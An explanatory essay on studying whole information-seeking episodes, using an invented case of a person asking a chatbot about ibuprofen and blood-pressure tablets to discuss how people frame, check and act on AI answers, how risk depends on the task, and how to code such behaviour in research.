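# Studying whole information-seeking episodes to understand how people check and use AI answers

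## What an information-seeking episode is

An information-seeking episode is everything a person does about one gap in their knowledge, from noticing the gap to using or abandoning what they found, across all the tools and people they consult. Researchers call the gap an information need. Wilson's 1999 review, *Models in information behaviour research*, traces the study of how people deal with such needs back to a 1948 Royal Society conference on scientific information. Most of the classic studies are about libraries and paper. They still apply to chatbots, because a chatbot's answer is also just one event in the middle of an episode, and whether it helps the person depends a lot on what they were trying to do and what they do next.

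In an invented example, a person who hurt their back lifting boxes two days ago can't sleep. They have ibuprofen in the bathroom cabinet, but they have taken two blood pressure tablets every morning for years and vaguely remember that some painkillers don't mix with something. The pharmacy is shut and they have an early shift. At 11.40 pm they ask a chatbot, "Is ibuprofen safe with blood pressure tablets?"

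The chatbot replies that a short course is fine for many people, but that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and can harm the kidneys when taken with some tablets, especially water tablets, so it is best to ask a pharmacist. The person reads the first two lines carefully and skims the rest. One of their two morning tablets is a water tablet (a diuretic, which makes the body pass more salt and water), but the box shows only the drug's name and they have never thought of it as a water tablet.

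They might unfold the leaflet from the ibuprofen packet and look for their tablets in it. They might ask the chatbot if it is sure, which is a weak check. Or they might decide to ring the pharmacist tomorrow and take two ibuprofen tonight. Verification means any act meant to find out whether an answer is correct, so the plan to ring doesn't count until they ring. Deferred verification is checking that they put off until later, such as when they are standing at the cabinet with the packet open. Then they take the ibuprofen, take something else, or take nothing. Unless they asked the chatbot a follow-up question, the company's log holds only one question, one answer and the time of each.

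### The need behind the question

The typed question leaves out nearly everything that matters: the names of the tablets, the dose, how many nights this might go on, and the person's real goal, which is to sleep. People left out the same kinds of details when they asked librarians for help, long before chatbots. Taylor's 1968 paper *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* gave the standard account of this, drawing on taped interviews with librarians who served specialists such as engineers. It described four levels of need. The visceral need is only a vague dissatisfaction, here the unease about the cabinet. The conscious need is a rambling idea in the person's head, here something about painkillers, their tablets and work tomorrow. The formalized need is a proper statement of that idea: can I take ibuprofen tonight, given these two drugs, and if not, what else would let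 me sleep? The compromised need is the question the person actually asks the system, cut down to what they expect it can handle.

The step from need to typed question is the person's framing, and it includes whatever they leave out. A good librarian works backwards from it. Taylor's interviewees told of a request for a directory address that turned into a search on molds, and of someone who wanted to confirm that a certain place existed and turned out to need information on rat repellents. Most of them thought the critical thing to find out was why the person was asking, since people who can't define what they want can usually talk about what it is for. A chatbot can do this too, by asking which tablets and for how long, and when it does, some of the loss gets repaired. When it just answers, the compromised question stands. (The four levels themselves are not a result of the interviews. Taylor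 brought them over from earlier work and called them convenient points along a continuum.)

In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) hypothesised that an information need arises when someone recognises an anomaly in what they know about a topic or situation, which they called an anomalous state of knowledge (ASK). In general, that person can't specify what would resolve the anomaly, because doing so would require the knowledge they lack. The paper used this idea to challenge the "best match" principle, on which a search system returns whichever text most resembles the request. A document sets out what its author knows, while a request comes from what the asker doesn't know, so the researchers saw no good reason to expect the two to look alike. Of the 35 people in their design study, only two had a state of knowledge for which best-match searching seemed appropriate.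 This was the researchers' judgement of fit, not a measurement of how well those people's searches went.

The person has to recognise the anomaly. In the ibuprofen case, they recognise a gap in their knowledge about painkillers but not about their own morning tablets, so they never ask about the tablets. Belkin and colleagues also held that the person's problem is the standard for deciding whether the anomaly has been resolved. The chatbot could therefore give a faultless answer to the question about blood pressure tablets in general without solving this person's problem.

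### How the search moves

*Inside the Search Process* (Kuhlthau, 1991) added people's feelings, which earlier work had mostly ignored, and divided a search into six stages. In initiation, a person first notices that they lack knowledge and feels uncertain and apprehensive. In selection, they settle on a topic or an approach and often feel some optimism. Exploration tends to make them feel worse again, because sources disagree with one another and with what the person already believed, and some people give up at this point. One participant described the early part of the search by saying "anxiety is in the pit of the stomach". Formulation is the turning point, where the person arrives at a focused view of their own. In collection, they gather material that bears on that view and grow more confident. In presentation, they use the material and feel relieved or disappointed.

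The stages don't fit the ibuprofen case well. Kuhlthau developed them by studying 26 able high-school seniors who were writing research papers, then tested them on larger groups. The last group was 385 library users at 21 sites, most of them students with an assigned paper. The *Information Search Process* page at Rutgers, Kuhlthau's own university, describes the framework as based on extensive research projects with a deadline. Someone with a question at midnight, by contrast, goes from apprehension to relief in about a minute and may not explore at all.

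Some of the findings still apply. Half of the library users never showed signs of reaching a focused view of their topic, but they finished anyway. In a separate study of high-school students, those whose confidence rose more during the project got somewhat better grades (a correlation of 0.33, or about a tenth of the variation), but the rise in confidence was unrelated to the quality or variety of their sources. Writing a term paper differs from asking about a medicine, but a researcher who sees that a chatbot reassured someone should be slow to conclude that the person had good grounds to feel reassured.

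In *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface*, Bates (1989) disputed the assumption that a search serves one fixed question and ends in one set of results. In real searches, she argued, each new piece of information gives people new ideas, and the question itself changes, not just its wording. People also collect what they need in bits, from different places and by different methods. She called this berrypicking, because huckleberries do not come in bunches and have to be picked in the same way. Someone with back pain, for example, may start by asking whether ibuprofen is safe, learn that it depends on the kind of tablet, read the box, wonder whether paracetamol would do, and end up asking how long a bad back ought to last. The evidence Bates cites is nearly all about academics and students, and her extension of the idea to everyone else is a suggestion,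 though a very plausible one.

Ellis (1989), in *A Behavioural Approach to Information Retrieval System Design*, divided the information-seeking habits of academic social scientists into six characteristics. Ellis, Cox and Hall (1993), in *A Comparison of the Information Seeking Patterns of Researchers*, found no fundamental difference among physical scientists. Wilson's review lists eight characteristics, adding verifying and ending. Ellis did not claim that they come in a fixed order, but Wilson thinks it reasonable to put verifying second to last. That order suits a scholar finishing a paper, but the person at the medicine cabinet may well check after taking the tablets or the next morning.

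### What a chatbot takes over

Ellis's list is a handy way to see which parts of the work move to the machine.

| Behaviour | The ibuprofen episode without a chatbot | The same episode with one |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | The person picks a first source: leaflet, search engine, a friend who is a nurse | Still the person's job, and it now consists of framing one question |
| Chaining | They follow a link from a general page to one on drug interactions | The chatbot follows leads; the person does so only if they open a cited link |
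| Browsing | They skim a page of results | The chatbot does this |
| Differentiating | They trust a health service over a forum | The chatbot chooses; the person sees the choice only if they look at the sources |
| Monitoring | They notice, months later, that a new prescription changes things | Still the person |
| Extracting | They pick out the lines about their kind of tablet | The chatbot does it first, then the person does it again on the answer, and may read two lines |
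| Verifying | They compare sources or ask a pharmacist | Still mostly the person |
| Ending | They decide that they know enough | Still the person, and probably sooner |

*Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents* (White, 2024) describes the same shift from the search industry's perspective. People who use an AI agent hand it the work of breaking a goal into smaller searches, examining results pages and combining what they find. White lists the loss of control and of learning among the drawbacks. He also sorts tasks by how hard they are for people and for AI, and places verifying and deciding among those that are easy for people and hard for AI.

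White calls those examples anecdotal, and they date from 2024. Systems that search the web and compare sources before answering now do a good deal of checking. But even a better model would have only the information about the two boxes in the bathroom that the person types or photographs. A system can select, compare and combine sources, but the person still has to notice the need, frame it, supply the facts of the case, judge whether the answer fits them, and act, for example by taking the tablets.

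In Kuhlthau's exploration stage, people who read two sources that disagree feel uncomfortable, which gives them a reason to look further. A chatbot that combines the sources into one smooth answer may remove that reason by hiding the disagreement. This seems likely, though it is an inference from research on libraries. People often didn't compare sources carefully before chatbots either. One librarian Taylor interviewed gave chemists and engineers lists of conflicting measurements, on the understanding that they would weigh them up, and guessed that about 1% did. Others took the first number, the average, or whichever number best matched their own.

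### The work task

People look things up because of a larger job or life situation, which researchers call the work task. Here, the work task is getting through the night with a bad back and being fit for the early shift. In a 1999 doctoral thesis on information seeking at work, Byström defined a task as a part of someone's duties, performed for a purpose, with a recognisable beginning and end. She insisted that researchers should study the task as the person perceives it. Several people can understand the same assignment as quite different tasks.

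Byström took from the information scientist Gernot Wersig a useful way to divide the information a task requires: what the person already has, what they lack, and what they have but don't manage to recall or connect. If a nurse once told the person to avoid anti-inflammatory painkillers, but it doesn't occur to them that ibuprofen is one, the advice doesn't help them tonight. Circumstances also affect which sources people use. Byström had found earlier that journalists short of time consulted about as many sources as usual but of different kinds, with fewer experts among them. Someone with a question at 11.40 pm is also unlikely to reach an expert.

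Tasks also differ in complexity. Byström and Järvelin (1995), in *Task complexity affects information seeking and use*, sorted them by how far a person can determine in advance what information the task needs, what process to follow and what the outcome will look like. *Task complexity affects information use*, a later questionnaire study in city administration, describes five classes, from automatic information processing, which a machine could do entirely, to genuine decisions. The complexity of the ibuprofen question depends on who has it. A pharmacist with the patient's list of drugs knows which facts to look at and in what order, so the task is close to routine. The person in the bathroom doesn't know that the kind of tablet matters, so they can't say in advance what they need to find out, which makes their task much more complex.

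Byström and Järvelin also distinguished information about the problem at hand from general knowledge of the subject and from knowledge of how to solve such problems. A chatbot has plenty of general knowledge of the subject, but it has to get the particular facts from the person, who has already left out most of them in framing the problem.

### Query, session, episode

A query is a single request to a system, such as the line typed at 11.40. A session is a run of recorded activity with no long pause in it. Researchers who have only logs use sessions as a stand-in for episodes, but the two may not match. If the person, still awake, also asks the chatbot about train times for Saturday, one session contains two episodes. If they ask a pharmacist the next day and type a second question about paracetamol that evening, one episode is split across two sessions, and neither includes the most important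 conversation, the one with the pharmacist.

The mismatch gets worse as the task gets larger. Vakkari notes in *Information search patterns in complex tasks* that complex tasks typically generate several successive search sessions. White draws such a task as a tree, with the overall goal at the top, its parts below, and single actions such as queries and clicks at the bottom. A traditional search engine can observe only those actions, but a chatbot can sometimes observe higher levels because people tell it about them. The log would have contained a piece of the work task if the person had written that they couldn't sleep and had work at six, but they didn't.

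A work task can contain several information needs (whether to take ibuprofen, whether to see a doctor, whether to call in sick), each with its own episode, and each episode can run over several sessions and over conversations that no computer records. Researchers often have to set a rule for where one episode ends and the next begins. Wilson describes a narrower use of the term in Belkin's "episode model", which is later than the ASK paper and treats an episode as a sequence of interactions between a person and one retrieval system. An information-seeking episode in the full sense starts earlier, with the unease about the cabinet, and includes the use of what the person found. Older research is thinnest on that use. Wilson pointed out in 1981 that hardly anyone studied what people did with information once they had it, and in 1999 he wrote that this was still more or less true within information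 science.

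## Why the risk of an AI answer depends on the task around it

A pharmacy student revising for an exam could ask a chatbot the same question as the person with the bad back: "Is ibuprofen safe with blood pressure tablets?" Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells both of them that the combination is safe for everyone. The student has a textbook open and will probably notice the mistake, and if they don't, they may lose a mark. The patient has no textbook, can't ask a pharmacist because the pharmacy is shut, and is about to take the ibuprofen.

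A grader has to give both answers the same grade, because they answer the same question identically. Their likely harm is very different, so the grade can't measure harm.

### What the question leaves out

People cut their questions down for chatbots, as they did for Taylor's librarians. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 real queries to a commercial AI assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. Some left the goal unclear ("help me work on this text"), and others omitted details the answer depends on, such as the budget in a request for a laptop.

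*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in the questions researchers use to test chatbots. Three AI models agreed that 1,881 of 3,580 queries from five test sets needed more context. One of the paper's examples is "Is coffee good for you?", where a reply about antioxidants could be a bad one for somebody with high blood pressure. The team asked people and AI models to compare pairs of replies, with or without invented facts about the asker. Raters who had the facts agreed with one another somewhat more often, and in some comparisons they favored a different chatbot.

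*What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, notes that people with health questions often leave things out because they don't know what matters. In one recurring pattern, a person asks how to lower a lab value and only later mentions that their clinician called it genetic.

People usually leave out the purpose of their question as well. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 41% of the people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. The answer directly informs that decision, but they can easily ask without mentioning it.

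### A calculation with two people

The risk from a wrong answer splits into four factors:

expected harm per episode = P(the answer is wrong or unsuitable) × P(the error survives checking, given that the answer is wrong) × P(the person acts on it, given that it survives) × severity

"Unsuitable" answers include those that are true in general but bad for the person asking. Severity is the average harm after the person acts on the answer, including cases where no harm occurs. Taking ibuprofen for one night usually does no damage, but taking it for two weeks might.

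The figures below are invented, to show how the factors combine.

| | Pharmacy student | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong or unsuitable | 5% | 5% |
| Error survives checking | 40% | 90% |
| Person acts on the surviving error | 5% | 60% |
| Episodes in which someone acts on an error | 0.1% | 2.7% |

The chatbot is equally good in both columns, yet the patient is 27 times as likely to act on an error. If acting on an error also harms the patient ten times as much as the student on average, the patient's expected harm is 270 times as large. In practice the first row would differ too, since some answers that are good for the student are unsuitable for the patient.

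A more accurate chatbot lowers the patient's risk, but it can still be higher than the student's. If 1% of answers were wrong instead of 5%, the patient would act on an error in 0.54% of episodes, still more than five times the student's rate with the less accurate chatbot. The factors can also change together. If the error rate halves to 2.5%, but the student comes to trust the chatbot and their checks catch 30% of errors instead of 60%, the student's risk falls only from 0.1% to about 0.09%.

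The mix of askers matters as well. If one asker in ten is like the patient and the rest are like the student, a thousand questions lead to 2.7 acted-on errors among the hundred patients and 0.9 among the nine hundred students. A tenth of the askers then account for three quarters of the acted-on errors, and the overall average, 0.36%, describes nobody. (Conversation logs give some idea of how common risk-sensitive questions really are.)

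The second factor, the share of wrong answers that get through, is the easiest one to get wrong. It can't be worked out from how often people check AI answers, because they don't check at random. Suppose someone reads 100 answers, five of them wrong, and checks 50. If they mostly check answers that look odd, and the wrong ones read smoothly, they might check 49 right answers and one wrong one, so at least four of the five errors would get through. Somebody else might check only the five answers that contradict what they already know, and those could be exactly the wrong ones. In that case no errors would get through, provided the checks work.

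A check can also fail to reveal the error. The survival rate of wrong answers is therefore 1 − P(the person checks, given a wrong answer) × P(the check reveals the error). The student's 40% could come from checking 75% of wrong answers by a method that works 80% of the time. The patient's 90% could come from checking 20% of them by a method that works half the time. The check must also happen before the person acts on the answer, since calling the pharmacist tomorrow can't change which tablets the patient takes tonight.

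### Good answers and poor outcomes

The clearest evidence that a chatbot can do well while its users do badly is a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 1,298 adults in the UK to test LLMs (large language models, the systems behind chatbots). Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant played the patient and used either one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

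When the researchers gave the chatbots the full scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

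The losses came at two points. During the conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their rate with the full text, partly because participants hadn't told them everything they knew. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. The person added symptoms later in only seven of those. The second loss came afterwards, when participants left correct suggestions out of their final answers.

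This second loss gives some evidence about the survival factor. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists had 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. If everything on those lists had come from the chatbot, participants would have kept about two thirds of the right suggestions and over half of the wrong ones. This rough calculation from published averages suggests that people dropped suggestions without being very good at telling which were wrong. Two participants seem to have relied on how human or confident the chatbot sounded. Another apparently verified the chatbot's suggestions by deliberately holding back a piece of information and later testing them against it.

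The trial was limited because participants were paid £2.25 to play a role, without pain or fear, and chose an option on a scale instead of actually going to hospital or staying at home. The data are from August to October 2024, and today's models are much stronger. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether stronger models would improve results for real users or only widen the gap.

### Raters who know who is asking

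The trial is mostly about what people do with answers. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) is relevant to the first factor and to severity, because it tests how safe an answer looks to a rater who knows the person's circumstances. The researchers wrote general questions about health and money, modelled on Reddit posts, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, and the researchers picked three at each level for every theme. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as low income, isolation and chronic illness. An AI judge (OpenAI's o3) then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once with a client's profile.

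The answers scored about 5 ("safe") when rated for a generic user, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. For clients of medium vulnerability, scores fell by about a point on health questions and barely changed on money questions. Low-vulnerability clients had scores of 5 to 6, so the generic rating was, if anything, too low for them.

Users can mention their circumstances when they ask a question. Kempermann and colleagues tested how much this helps by adding one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They asked professionals which facts mattered most and regular chatbot users which they would be most likely to mention. The two lists overlapped heavily (on average 4.5 of the top five facts on health themes) and gave similar results. With more facts in the question, the rating of answers for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, about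 a point below the generic rating. But people don't always mention what they say they would, and more than half of the conversations Bean and colleagues read closely began with information missing.

The study's weak point is its AI judge. The researchers didn't validate it against human experts, and it may mark every answer down a bit out of general caution when it reads a long list of someone's troubles. The direction of the effect is still believable, since professionals also give different advice to different clients, but I would put little weight on the exact figure of two points.

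### Correct help for harmful purposes

A correct answer can also do harm. An old friend and a violent former partner can both ask how to find someone's current address from public records, and an accurate explanation helps both of them. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, distinguish three cases. In misuse, the user means to hurt someone. In the other two, the user means no harm, but either the user or someone else suffers it, as when a manager trusts a biased AI judgement and turns down a good applicant.

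For misuse, the first three factors of the formula no longer fit. Checking even increases the risk, because a careful person who verifies each step is more likely to succeed. The risk depends instead on how likely the person is to try, how much the help raises their chance of success, and how bad success would be. How much the help adds depends on what the same person could have done without AI, using a search engine, a library or a knowledgeable friend. If they would have succeeded 30% of the time anyway and succeed 32% of the time with a chatbot (again, invented figures), the chatbot has added two percentage points, even if its answer looks alarming. If they would otherwise never have succeeded, it has added all 32. This is why trials of help with harmful tasks include a group without AI.

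The 2.7% for the patient is a gross figure, so it should also be compared with the risk they would face without a chatbot. They might have asked a forum or just taken the tablets, and either could be worse. Bean and colleagues' control group is valuable because it shows how well people do without a chatbot.

### What tests of answers are still good for

Testing answers alone is inexpensive, and a developer can repeat the test on every new version of a model. It also catches errors at the source. Because the first factor multiplies all the others, halving it halves the harm for everyone if nothing else changes. Some failures show up even without users. For example, a test of answers alone would have shown that the chatbots in Bean and colleagues' trial chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time.

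These tests are much worse at predicting what happens to people. Bean and colleagues found that the trial results were largely uncorrelated with the same models' scores on matching questions from a medical exam benchmark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark questions while participants in the trial scored below 20%. They also tried replacing the participants with AI-simulated patients. These named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the humans did, and their scores in each scenario had no relationship with the humans' scores.

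Even the error rate from such a test depends on how the tester asks. In a study that used scenarios written by clinicians, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that more natural interaction raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, and that forcing the model to choose between four lettered options was a strong cause of failure in some cases. A developer can still use a fixed test to compare this month's model with last month's, but it is much more doubtful that the formula can use the test's failure rate as the chance of a wrong answer at 11.40 pm.

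Ibrahim and colleagues make the general case for evaluating interactions as well as outputs. They argue that most safety tests score single replies to prompts that researchers wrote, assume one universal user, and measure what a model can produce but not its effect on anyone. A reply that contains manipulative language may not change what the reader decides. They propose building tests around what users are trying to do and measuring changes in people's beliefs and actions, with live participants, chat logs or simulated users depending on the budget. They also point to harms that build up over months of conversation even though each message would pass a safety test, and the per-episode formula misses those harms too.

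They would keep tests of answers, and accept that these work well for toxic or illegal content, where the harm is in the text itself. They also note that once an experiment with people has shown that a particular model behaviour leads to a particular harm, developers can test for that behaviour cheaply. That seems the right way to divide the work, though somebody has to run the expensive study first.

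### Chatbots that ask

A chatbot could ask which tablets the person takes before answering, which would reveal much of the difference between the student and the patient. This is a serious objection, because history-taking works. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic study in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

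People also seem to like chatbots that ask questions before answering. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google, 2025) reports four studies with 163 people who brought their own health questions. In the first, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked several questions before answering to one that answered at once. In the last, 130 people used both an ordinary chatbot and one built to ask for context, in random order. The second asked a specific clarifying question in about 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. People found the questioning chatbot more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which to use next time.

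In the second study, the chatbot scattered questions through long answers, and only one participant in ten answered a question directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them as something to think about later. The team fixed this by putting the questions in a separate column. All four studies were about how people felt and how they conversed. The researchers told participants not to treat the output as advice or act on it, so the results don't show whether the answers were right or what anyone would have done with them.

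Better evidence on accuracy now comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), also largely from Google, which randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to five versions of a chatbot. In one version the user led the conversation, as with most consumer chatbots, and in the other four the chatbot asked follow-up questions. These four were about 28% more accurate on average, measured by how often the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses included the one the user had received from a clinician, among the minority who reported one. They ran on a fairly old model, so this also suggests that results with real users can improve when the chatbot does more to gather information. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) similarly found that when a patient has left out something relevant, obtaining it helps far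 more than rewording the question.

Ordinary chatbots rarely ask for missing information unprompted. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, seven models, including leading ones, asked a follow-up question for fewer than 11% of incomplete queries. After special training, a model obtained the missing information for over 88% of vague queries, but the user was simulated and answered every relevant question, which real people don't do.

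A model can ask questions before giving advice and still miss the one that matters. Hua and colleagues ran four scenarios on three models in July 2026. Without special instructions, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything in nine of the twelve combinations. None did so when instructed to ask first. But in one scenario, a simulated patient who was vomiting also had diabetes and would reveal it only if asked. The diabetes came out early in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. These numbers are tiny, and the models did escalate once they learned the key fact, so the test shows only that this failure can happen.

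The objection is right that a good interviewer can shrink the first factor a lot, and perhaps reduce the error rate more for patients than for students, but the later factors remain. People can only report what they know. If asked whether they take a water tablet, the patient with the bad back would honestly say no, so the chatbot would need to ask for the names on the boxes. The chatbot can ask what the patient plans to do, but it doesn't see whether they ring the pharmacist or open the packet. Better questions might even make people check less. One participant in the first Google study said that being asked questions made them feel a little more confident in the chatbot. That added confidence is reasonable if the answer really is better, but otherwise it is a problem.

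An AI assistant's answers can suit a person better without being safer. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which was offered to 5,960 adults, compared a structured assistant with a plain chatbot. Clinicians judged that conversations with the structured assistant suited each patient's health context better, but they rated medical safety similarly high for both. Participants also felt better prepared with the structured assistant. Preparing for an appointment is a fairly forgiving task because the patient will then see a doctor.

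### Whether tasks vary too much to measure

Finally, someone could accept all of this and still object that it is useless in practice, because there are too many tasks and kinds of people to run a trial for each. Kempermann and colleagues themselves acknowledge that testing so many combinations of users and situations may be intractable.

But the formula needs only a few quantities, which researchers can estimate for broad groups of tasks. It helps to know whether the person could recognise a wrong answer, has the time and means to check, and can undo what they do next. Byström and Järvelin similarly sorted work by how much a person can determine in advance, without listing every task. Kempermann and colleagues suggest starting with highly vulnerable people in high-stakes situations, which is sensible if a small share of users faces most of the risk.

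Rough estimates can still be useful. Suppose the invented figures for the patient were much too high, and that 60% of errors survive checking, not 90%, and the patient acts on 40% of those, not 60%. The patient would then act on an error in 1.2% of episodes, still twelve times the student's figure. The objection is right that rough estimates can't separate groups of tasks whose risks differ only by a factor of two. It is also right that estimates can go out of date. People bring new tasks to chatbots as the chatbots improve, so two-year-old figures for how often errors survive checking, or how often people act on them, may no longer hold. A full estimate therefore needs ranges as well as single numbers, and fresh observations of what people do.

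## Setting up a study

Suppose a team wants to study people who ask chatbots about medicines. A good research question would specify the people, the situation and the condition, such as "When an adult asks a chatbot about a medicine they are about to take, and the answer is wrong for them, how often do they find out before they take it?" This is better than asking whether people check the answers, because the risk formula has no term for that. The closest is the second term, the share of wrong answers that survive checking.

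Each term needs different evidence. To estimate how often answers are wrong or unsuitable, the team needs a pharmacist who knows the asker's circumstances to grade them. To estimate survival, it needs answers it knows are wrong and a record of what the person did before acting. To find out whether the person acted, it has to contact them after the chat ends. Severity is the hardest to observe, and teams will usually have to borrow a figure from medical research.

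Wrong answers are also scarce. If 5% of answers are wrong, a team that follows 300 answers will see about 15 wrong ones. If 12 of those survive checking, the estimated survival rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 93%. The team could run an experiment with planted errors to get many more wrong answers, or it could describe how people check without estimating the survival rate. Both are worth doing, as long as the descriptive study doesn't present its checking rate as a survival rate.

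### Where an episode starts and ends

Only the participant can see when an episode starts, so researchers need to mark the start with something else, such as the first action the participant can date, and ask what led up to it. The end is easier to see when the participant uses what they found, but many episodes trail off without a clear end, so researchers also need a cut-off, such as seven days after the first question.

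The most useful rule for deciding which queries belong to the same episode comes from *Beyond the Session Timeout* (Jones and Klinkner, 2008), which put two queries in the same goal if they had the same criteria for success. Annotators labelled every query that 312 people typed into Yahoo's search engine over three days, grouping queries into goals, each a single information need, and related goals into missions. A goal roughly corresponds to an episode, and a mission to a work task. By this rule, "Is ibuprofen safe with blood pressure tablets?" and "Would paracetamol be better?" belong to one episode, because both are answered once the person knows what to take tonight. "How long should a bad back last?" has different criteria for success, so it starts a new episode within the same work task.

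An episode also continues after an interruption if the person comes back with the same test of success, even the next day. In the Yahoo data, people returned to 16% of goals after doing something else or mixed them with other goals, and 15% of goals contained a break of at least 30 minutes. Researchers who have only logs can divide them into sessions more accurately by comparing the meaning of queries as well as the time between them, instead of relying on a fixed pause, as *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) did with millions of requests from AI search tools.

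A single session often contains several episodes. *Extracting Hierarchies of Search Tasks & Subtasks via a Bayesian Nonparametric Approach* (2017) cites research in which more than half of search sessions contained more than two tasks. If someone asks in one message whether they can take ibuprofen and which pharmacy opens first, the message belongs to two episodes. If they then ring the pharmacist about both, the call is an event in both episodes but counts once in a tally of phone calls.

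An episode can end without a result because the person gives up or no longer needs the answer, for example because a sore back gets better. If the study ends or loses touch with the person before either happens, coders should mark the episode as open, because the person had not given up when observation ended. Deleting open episodes would remove many deferred checks, since people who put off using an answer also put off checking it. It is more accurate to keep these episodes and report the checking rate as a range. If 20 of 100 episodes are still open, and people checked something in 30 of the other 80, the eventual rate lies between 30% and 50%.

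Jones and Klinkner's annotators inferred people's goals from the logs alone, and the researchers left it to later work to compare these inferences with people's own accounts. A team that can talk to its participants should ask them what would have settled the matter.

### The codes

A code is a label that a researcher, following a written rule, attaches to something a person did. The scheme below covers framing, verification and acting. One answer can have several codes.

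| Code | Apply it when | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Framing** | | |
| Disclosed | The person gave the chatbot a fact that the answer depends on | A photo of the box counts. So does a fact the chatbot kept from an earlier chat, with a note saying so |
| Left out | The chatbot never got such a fact | Note whether the person knew it. Someone who doesn't know that a tablet is a water tablet could still have given its name |
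| **Verification** | | |
| Opened the cited source | They followed the chatbot's link to see whether the answer was right | Opening it only to read more doesn't count. Note whether they found the relevant passage |
| Consulted another source | They looked in a leaflet, book, website or search results | If they read only the AI summary above the search results, use the next code |
| Asked another AI | They put the question or the answer to a different model | The same chatbot in a fresh chat belongs in the next row |
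| Asked the same AI again | They challenged it, told it to recheck, or asked afresh | A follow-up question counts only if its purpose is to test the answer |
| Relied on prior knowledge | They compared the answer with something they already knew | "It sounded right" doesn't count unless they can name what they compared it with |
| Asked a person | They asked somebody whether the answer was right | Repeating the answer to a partner doesn't count. If the partner corrects it unasked, record an error caught without a check |
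| Deferred | They put off the check until they needed the information, then did it | Add the code for the kind of check. If they acted first, mark the check as too late |
| Only intended | They said they would check, and haven't | Every promised check stays here until it happens |
| **Acting** | | |
| Used | They did, decided or wrote something because of the answer | Deciding against ibuprofen counts. Note if they had already planned to do the same thing |
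| Adapted | They changed the answer and then used it | Correcting the spelling is using it. Changing the dose is adapting it |
| Passed on | They told somebody else | Sending it to a friend with "is this right?" is asking a person |
| Dropped | They finished the episode without drawing on the answer | If they may still use it, the episode is open |

Before anyone reads the chats, a pharmacist should list the facts that the answers depend on, such as the names of the other tablets, the dose, any kidney trouble and how many nights this might go on. Without this list, coders will notice a missing fact only if it came to light later.

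Some of the borderline rules come from the codebook in *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues, 2026), which sorts students' descriptions of how they check AI answers. The codebook counts a follow-up question as a check only if its function is to expose errors. It also has a default for vague statements, so a student who writes only that they "prompt further" after suspecting a mistake gets the code for probing questions. Its one difference from the table is that it groups a fresh run of the same tool with other AI models. The table separates them because the same model may well repeat its own mistake, which matters in a study of errors that survive checking.

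The rule about AI summaries follows *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), which grouped search engines' AI summaries with chatbots, separately from ordinary web pages.

A team may also have to split codes after seeing some data. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academics use chatbots for their own research and began with a single group of source-checking codes. They later separated checks that a source existed from checks that it was reputable. Coders should also note whether the person checked that the source matches the chatbot's description of it, since even a real paper in a good journal may not.

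The last two verification codes are easy to confuse, and confusing them can change a result. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) had people learn about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google and keep a diary. The 98 entries they analysed from the ChatGPT group described seven checks and three intentions to check with no check reported. Counting the intentions as checks would have raised the total by more than 40%. In the study of academics, six of the 16 put off verification until they needed the information for their own work. Their sessions lasted an hour, so the researchers couldn't see whether the checks happened. Under the scheme above, those checks stay coded as "only intended" until someone follows up with the participants.

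Coders should also record when each check happened and whether it confirmed the answer, contradicted it or left the person unsure. If they record only that a person checked, the study can't measure how often checks catch errors.

### What to divide by

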